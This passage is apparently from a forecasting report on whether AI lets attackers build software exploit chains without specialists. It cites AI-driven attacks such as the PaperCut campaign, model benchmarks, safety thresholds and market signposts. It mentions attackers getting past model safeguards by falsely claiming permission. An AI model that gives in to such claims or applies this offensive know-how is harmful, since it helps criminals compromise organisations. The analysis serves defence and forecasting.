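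There are few real estimates of the share of effort spent finding flaws, and they differ widely. Lair (2026) writes in *From AI Agents to RCE* that a security researcher spends most of the day reading code, sometimes thousands of lines to find the few that matter. If that is also true of people who build chains, they could more than double their output if they no longer had to find the flaws themselves. In Anthropic's early Firefox work, finding flaws cost about a tenth as much as trying to exploit them. That makes the share 9 per cent, so removing this work would multiply output by only 1.1. But these figures are the cost of running a model, mostly on failed exploits, so they are weak evidence of how a human team divides its time.

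The "at most" in the calculation holds only if the rest of the work stays the same. But a team with plenty of flaws can pick those that fit together easily. If that halved the remaining 70 per cent of the work, output would rise to 2.9 times its original level.

A group that can't build any chains also gains nothing from a 1.4-fold increase, because the calculation only multiplies what a group can already do. Even a 90 per cent cut in labour doesn't help that group if the last tenth of the work still takes a specialist. More groups can build chains only when the work left for people no longer requires expertise, even if there is still a lot of it.

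### States and spyware firms

If AI made flaws easy to find, states with their own exploit teams would benefit immediately, because they already employ people who can turn those flaws into chains. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that groups linked to China and North Korea had shown significant interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities. States without exploit teams would find it hard to catch up as long as chaining needs specialists.

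Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects a much larger change. He argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results with confidence, had to work within complex classification structures, and could not assemble enough experts. He considers the shortage of experts the most important limit and expects AI agents to relieve it. AI would have to do much more than find flaws to bring about this change, since a 1.4-fold rise in output would hardly be enough to give cyber operations broad, lasting effects.

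If chaining became automatic, states would get many more chains but lose some of their lead. They would still have better intelligence about their targets and more patience to stay hidden.

Commercial spyware firms sell working access to phones and computers, which they build partly from software flaws. If flaws become cheaper to find but few people can chain them, the firms' costs fall and their customers still need them. They could lose business if chaining becomes automatic, because some customers could then build their own chains, and the firms would have to compete on delivery, concealment and support. In either case, their chains may stop working sooner, because software makers can use the same models to find and fix the flaws.

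There is little evidence about the firms, but independent sellers have begun to adapt. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers and found skilled users assembling "pipelines of zero-days to disclose or sell".

### Attackers who need only one flaw

Many criminals don't need a long chain. A web application often has no sandbox between it and the data it holds, so one flaw can be enough to steal that data. The difficulty of chaining never hindered these attackers much, so they benefit as soon as flaws and exploits become cheaper.

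One attacker in Talos's study used AI to turn public exploit code for a single flaw in web software into a system for collecting passwords and access keys. Talos saw no evidence of original vulnerability research or expert exploit writing, but one folder of the system's output held 3,048 files.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a more automated case in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that an AI framework called exploit_agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person. Google found the framework on an exposed server with data stolen from victims. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against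 real targets.

The published accounts do not describe exploit_agent as joining several flaws, so it is evidence of automatic N-day exploitation, not of automatic chain building. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* quotes Google on the "automated chaining of complex attack paths", but that phrase refers to a wider set of tools and seems to mean the stages of an intrusion, such as scanning, breaking in and moving between machines. According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

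A campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, chained two flaws. The first let an attacker bypass the login and the second let them run code, as The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) reports. On Windows, PaperCut runs with the highest level of rights by default, so the attacker needed no third exploit to control the machine.

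GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet attacks, reconstructed what happened. On 31 August 2026, four days after PaperCut published its advisory, an attacker who probably spoke Russian downloaded the advisory and the versions of the program from before and after the fix. The attacker used AI to compare them, develop exploits and test them in a private copy of a victim's network. Just under four hours after starting, they broke into a real server. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents began the full campaign and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

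This is good evidence that AI can help a criminal use a short chain on a large scale, but weak evidence that AI can invent one, because other attackers had already chained the same two flaws before the fix and this attacker searched for public exploits. A server program with no sandbox is also a much easier target than Chrome.

Criminals have used AI on unknown flaws too. The AI-built zero-day that Google reported in May was meant for mass exploitation, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit. But N-days may be a better choice for most criminals, because they save most of the searching.

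### What novices can do

The best evidence on novices comes from two RAND studies of the same challenges, which show how quickly the answer changed. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), randomly gave half of its 157 participants access to AI chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants then attempted three attacks from start to finish.

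AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, it raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by five, but nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first steps. The chatbots also refused at least one request from half of the people who used them.

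RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

In 2026, a novice with an agent could therefore probably solve challenges that a novice with a chatbot could not solve in 2025. But the second study did not repeat the randomised trial with new participants, and its targets had no active defenders. The challenges were also training exercises, which are much easier than building a full exploit chain against an up-to-date browser.

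Other studies find that experts still get more out of AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams under time pressure handed whole tasks to an AI assistant, and that how much this helped depended strongly on their expertise. In a November 2025 contest, AI made elite teams 4.1 times faster but teams overall only 1.4 times faster, according to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. Hack The Box sells security training, and the teams that brought AI agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. Both studies used older models than those available now.

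Talos's more recent logs support the same view. Unskilled attackers got malicious tools that technically worked, but struggled to improve or repair them. One man running a network of nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions had to keep arguing with the model to get it to fix his attack software.

Anthropic's records seem to conflict with this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

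But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and a failed attack can still be worrying. AI may be letting unskilled people attempt more ambitious attacks while skilled people still get better results. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

If chaining still needs specialists, novices will mainly get better at attacking unpatched servers and other targets where one flaw or a short, known chain is enough. If chaining becomes automatic, they could also attack phones and browsers, provided they can get a good enough model.

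### Defenders

Defenders do best if AI finds flaws cheaply and chaining stays hard. They only have to find and fix flaws, so a shortage of specialists who can chain flaws together doesn't slow them down.

Defenders would also gain something from automatic chaining, because companies could use working exploits to identify urgent flaws and check whether their monitoring would detect an attack. But attackers would get the same exploits, and organisations that patch slowly would be worst off. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut installations that GreyNoise counted, mainly because schools and universities use the software heavily.

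### How far behind are open-weight models?

Safeguards and restricted access don't constrain an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. These controls can therefore stop novices from chaining exploits at most until open-weight models catch up with restricted ones.

In May 2026, GLM 5.1 could trigger some of ExploitBench's V8 flaws but never escaped the inner sandbox. By November, its successor GLM-5.3 had produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, according to Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026). The model worked from the public advisory and the patch, at a median cost of $25.42. For 80 per cent of the flaws where it built a working exploit, Anyday found no public exploit that the model could have copied.

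The article promotes Anyday's own service, which gives working exploits to verified defenders. Its headline figure includes flaws for which the model produced only a crash. The article describes only one complete privilege escalation, on Linux, which cost $48.65. That figure covers a single successful run, so it can't be compared with the $2,000 average for Mythos Preview's Windows exploits.

Mythos Preview had written Linux exploits of this kind by April, about seven months before Anyday's article, which gives a rough estimate of the lag for one fairly short task. The lag could be longer for browser chains, which Mythos Preview had also built by April. Anyday didn't test GLM-5.3 on those. Booz Allen Hamilton (2026), a consultancy that tested 18 American and Chinese models, concluded that the rest of the world's models were closing the gap quickly.

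Attackers are already choosing models with fewer restrictions. The PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, described another attacker who tried several models and also settled on DeepSeek. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked that attacker's forbidden requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was the attacker's. But in Talos's logs, attackers often got past safeguards just by claiming to have permission.

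### Do exploits limit attackers at all?

Some specialists think the debate about chaining is about the wrong bottleneck. Attackers also have to find suitable victims, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and do something useful with their access, and a stolen password can make an exploit unnecessary. If writing exploits took 20 per cent of the labour in an operation (another illustrative figure), eliminating that labour would raise output by only 25 per cent.

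The PaperCut campaign supports this view. The attacker's exploits worked on 440 installations, but the agents collected passwords from only 280 and deeper system secrets from 147. They gained control of the whole network at 12 organisations. Some of this drop is because the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked.

In Unit 42's case, the agent already had a public exploit that chained two flaws in n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It checked dozens of Chinese servers and found none with the settings the exploit needed. The same attacker, working by hand with other flaws, stole data from three organisations. Better exploit writing would have helped the agent little, because it couldn't find a vulnerable target.

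The accounts Anthropic banned show a similar pattern. Guru and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5 per cent used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). Matthews reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

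AI is now speeding up the later steps too, which weakens the argument. At one American high school, the PaperCut attacker took control of the network seven minutes after first breaking in. ITPro reports that another criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, the attackers had Claude Code run many stages of the operation.

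The argument is strongest for criminals who can choose among thousands of poorly protected victims. It is much weaker for a government that wants to read one careful person's up-to-date phone, which may have no password to steal and no old flaw to use. In that case the government needs a full chain and, for now, probably someone who can build it.

### Recommendations that depend on the answer

Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the bottleneck tasks where a little help from AI could quickly increase successful attacks. If chaining still needs specialists, the most useful test is whether novices with AI can choose and combine exploits. If it doesn't, testers would learn more by studying the steps after chaining, which is a reason to prefer RAND's proposal for tests with active defenders.

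They also advise AI companies to keep developing advanced abilities without enabling new attackers. Anthropic routes requests that could serve attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals. Such controls matter most if automatic chaining would give novices abilities they could not otherwise get, and only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

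## What observations would settle the question?

Forecasters can read the same evidence and still disagree, so it helps to agree in advance on what would change their minds. A good signpost is an event that has a deadline, can be checked by outsiders, bears on one point of disagreement and could turn out either way. One example is an open-weight model starting from a web page and getting code to run outside both sandboxes of the then-current version of Chrome by the end of 2027. If that happens, safeguards will no longer stop people without specialists from getting browser exploit chains. If serious attempts have all failed by then, specialists will have stayed important for longer than many people expect.

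### The AI companies' own thresholds

AI companies have already written down the levels of ability that would worry them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member of the Forum has published a safety framework covering advanced cyber threats. It adds that setting thresholds for these threats can be hard.

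OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, and the higher one, "Critical", comes closest to describing an AI that builds full chains alone. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can exploit many hardened systems, or carry out new kinds of complete attack on them, with little or no human direction. An online commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

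OpenAI's system card for Astra gives the fullest account of the evidence. In the browser test where experts could not suggest ideas, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the usual defences. The experts then asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained administrator rights from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

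The browser result is the best published evidence that a model can build a full chain against a current browser without ideas from experts. The request to adapt the exploit probably gave the model little expert help, since any attacker who tried the exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser would have seen it fail.

The evidence for the Critical rating as a whole is thinner. The rule requires success on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI reports success on two, which it does not name. It says it ran "several" such tests but does not say how many failed. OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system, but according to the later system card the finished exploit used only one, which makes it a single link rather than a chain.

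Irregular's outside tests also produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But the Elite category has only seven challenges, and Astra's failure to solve any of them is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 35 per cent. Irregular also kept the model off the public internet, whereas OpenAI gave it web access.

OpenAI's "Critical" rating deserves more weight than a claim in its advertising because the rating delays the company's own products. It makes a model sound powerful, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to welcome it, but the framework also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule the level out and was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's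 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company's largest planned training run was on hold.

Google's threshold is based on harm instead of autonomy. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind wrote in November 2025 that its work on cyber risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of such attacks. A model could therefore reach Google's level just by making expert teams faster, and Google might not place a model that built chains alone at that level if it thought the extra harm was small.

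Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model, which is no longer Google's newest, reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

Anthropic has two tiers, based on how much a model still needs people in large operations, and Mythos 5.1 is in the lower one. The three companies could therefore give equally skilled models quite different ratings, and no rating directly shows whether an attacker needs a specialist.

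The ratings can also go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so "Critical" may later mean something different. AISI warns, after testing two versions of Mythos Preview, that large gains in ability do not always come with a new model release. Anyone using a company's rating as an indicator should record the rule's wording and the model version.

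### Tests that would be hard to dispute

The most useful new evidence would be an exploit chain like Astra's with a complete record of what people did: the opening prompt, every later message, the tools in the workspace and the failed runs. If an untrained person could have written all the messages, the attacker did not need a specialist. Hints about technique in the record, or an expert's choice between two routes, would make that conclusion much weaker.

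An independent evaluator would then have to repeat the result several times. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, which would be enough for an attacker who can easily retry. Twenty failures in twenty attempts would lower that limit to 14 per cent. The evaluator would also need to give the model at least as much time as OpenAI did, because Astra took a total of 41 hours to reach the stable release.

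Testing without source code is partly under way. SRE-Bench, a benchmark that OpenAI used to test Astra, has 262 compiled programs derived from 19 private ones, so a model can't have seen their source code in training. OpenAI reports that Astra fully solved 99.2 per cent of the tasks with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tasks test whether a model can work out what a program does, and they let it examine and probe the program freely. A test relevant to remote services would also have to deny the model a copy of the program to practise on.

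Reliability would be easy to measure. An evaluator could hold back 50 computers with different software versions, hardware and security products, and let the model tune its exploit on other machines. If the exploit worked on 45 of the 50, its true success rate on such computers would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. Google's 2023 rules for V8 exploits required an 80 per cent success rate on a single known set-up.

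### Prices, bounties and patching times

Exploit prices can reflect what secretive buyers and sellers know, but other factors affect them too. In April 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits and resells them to governments, advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, $5 million for Android and $7 million for the iPhone. The highest offers on its 2019 list were $3 million. Both lists show maximum offers rather than actual payments, and both came out before models could build chains, so they provide a baseline for later prices.

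A fall in exploit prices wouldn't prove that AI had replaced specialists, because prices can also fall when exploits stop working sooner. Suppose a chain is worth $100,000 a month to a government and usually works for 20 months before somebody fixes one of its flaws, so the government should pay up to $2 million for it. If software makers use AI to find flaws faster and the chain lasts only five months, it is worth $500,000, even if building it takes as much expertise as before. Forecasters who use prices as evidence therefore also need to know how long exploits last.

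Bounties are easier to observe. Google's top reward for a full Chrome chain is $250,000, and XBOW's winning attempt cost about $40,000 in model charges, which leaves about $210,000 before salaries and earlier work. If people without exploit skills could do the same, many would have a strong reason to try, and outsiders would notice unfamiliar names in Google's release notes. Apple pays up to $2 million for chains comparable to those in commercial spyware, having doubled its top reward in October 2025.

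A lack of new claimants would be harder to interpret, because safeguards keep most people from using the models to build exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. Google also doesn't pay for flaws it already knows about, so a newcomer could build a working chain and earn nothing.

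The time from patch to exploit was falling long before AI could write exploits for hardened software. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the average time between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence about AI by itself. In tests in 2026, Mythos Preview took less than an hour to produce its first Firefox exploit, and the PaperCut attacker broke into a real server less than four hours after starting on the patch. But these were single exploits or a short, known chain. The fastest published browser case that started from public patches is Hacktron's, which took three days and stopped at the renderer.

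Attackers also benefit when vendors take longer to fix a chain than it took to build. XBOW finished its chain on 7 August, after a final build that took six days. According to The Hacker News, Google released the fix for one flaw on 25 August and for another on 3 September, 18 and 27 days after XBOW finished.

Hiring is the weakest market indicator. AI may lead companies to employ more exploit developers by making each one more productive, or fewer by doing their work, and intelligence agencies don't publish their staffing. The number of specialists needed for each chain is more informative. Dolan-Gavitt was the only researcher working with the agents on XBOW's winning chain, a task that he thinks once took four people.

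### The signposts in one table

The crux column uses the five cruxes that divide forecasters and two practical questions: whether the attacker needs an expert, and who has access to a strong enough model. Unless a row gives another date, the end of 2027 is a reasonable deadline.

| Signpost | Crux | State in December 2026 | Result that favours doing without specialists | Result that favours needing them |
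| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full chain on a current, fully defended target, with logs of all human input | Need for an expert | Astra built one, by OpenAI's account; no complete logs | An untrained person could have written every message | Logs contain technical hints or expert choices |
| An independent evaluator repeats it | Long coherent work | No success on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests | Five or more successes in 20 runs | None in 20 runs with equal time and tools |
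| An open-weight model does it | Access | GLM-5.3 has one published Linux privilege escalation | A full browser chain | Serious attempts all fail |
| Success without source code or debugger | Visibility of the target | Windows exploits without source code, but with a test machine that reported crashes | Success rates barely fall | Rates fall much further for models than for experts |
| Measured reliability across machines | Reliability | Few public measurements | Works on at least 80% of unseen machines | Works mainly where the model tuned it |
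| A way past a defence newer than the model's training data | Novelty | At least ten techniques new to outside experts; details withheld | The model finds one before people publish any | It succeeds only after people publish one |
| An AI-built full chain caught in a real attack | Need for an expert | AI exploits for patched web software, but no known full browser or phone chain | The attackers had no exploit developers | An experienced exploit team directed the work |
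| Time from patch to working exploit | Hardening | Hours for single exploits; three days for a renderer exploit | Full chains arrive before most users update | Only single exploits arrive that fast |
| Prices paid by brokers | Hardening | Up to $3 million offered for Chrome in April 2024 | Prices fall while exploits last as long as before | Prices hold or rise |
| Bounty rules and payouts | Need for an expert | Google's top Chrome reward is $250,000 | Newcomers win it repeatedly, or Google cuts it because of them | Only established teams win it |
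| Hiring of exploit developers | Need for an expert | No reliable public count | Fewer specialists per chain, and then none | The number per chain stops falling |

AI has already reached some milestones that would have seemed demanding in 2025. XBOW's reward showed that a commercially available model could do most of the work on a full Chrome chain, and Anthropic's October attacks added a second such chain from a stronger model. Models have also written exploits within hours of a patch. Arghire's report on Google's findings shows that automatic exploitation has been used in real attacks, but not that anyone has used an AI-built browser chain in one. The test in the first row of the table is half met, because OpenAI has described the rules for human involvement but has not published the record.

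### Signposts that mislead

Counts of reported flaws mostly measure how much people and models have searched. Anthropic's 62 Chrome flaws gave it plenty of material for a chain, but the count would be the same if its model couldn't combine any of them. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits are stronger evidence of exploitation, but they all cover the same link in a chain. A count can also rise because defenders are winning, since they have to find flaws to fix them.

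Scores on fixed tests lose their value quickly. In 2025 OpenAI tracked its models with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and by Astra's release the company had retired the test as too easy. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score has a different problem. The OpenAI system card reports that on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered another V8 flaw and used that instead. A remembered flaw can work against old software but not against a browser that has the fix.

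Contest wins have misled people before. Mayhem won DARPA's simplified contest ten years before AI built chains against ordinary browsers. The absence of a win can mislead too. Nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit at Pwn2Own in May 2026, probably in large part because of Mozilla's last-minute fix. Winning teams may also use AI heavily without saying how much it contributed.

The absence of public cases is weak evidence that no attacker has an AI-built full chain. Spies and spyware firms have strong reasons to keep quiet, and victims usually see only traces of an attack. Even a captured exploit may not show whether a person or an AI wrote it, because a careful attacker would delete comments like those that gave away the AI-built zero-day Google caught in May. Companies that want publicity also wait for fixes before they publish. XBOW's chain was more than two months old when The Hacker News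 reported it on 14 October.

A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none exist if outsiders would probably miss one. As a rough example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some attacker already has a full exploit chain built by AI without human experts. If one exists, the forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that outsiders would discover and recognise it within a year. After a year without a reported case, the forecaster's estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent.
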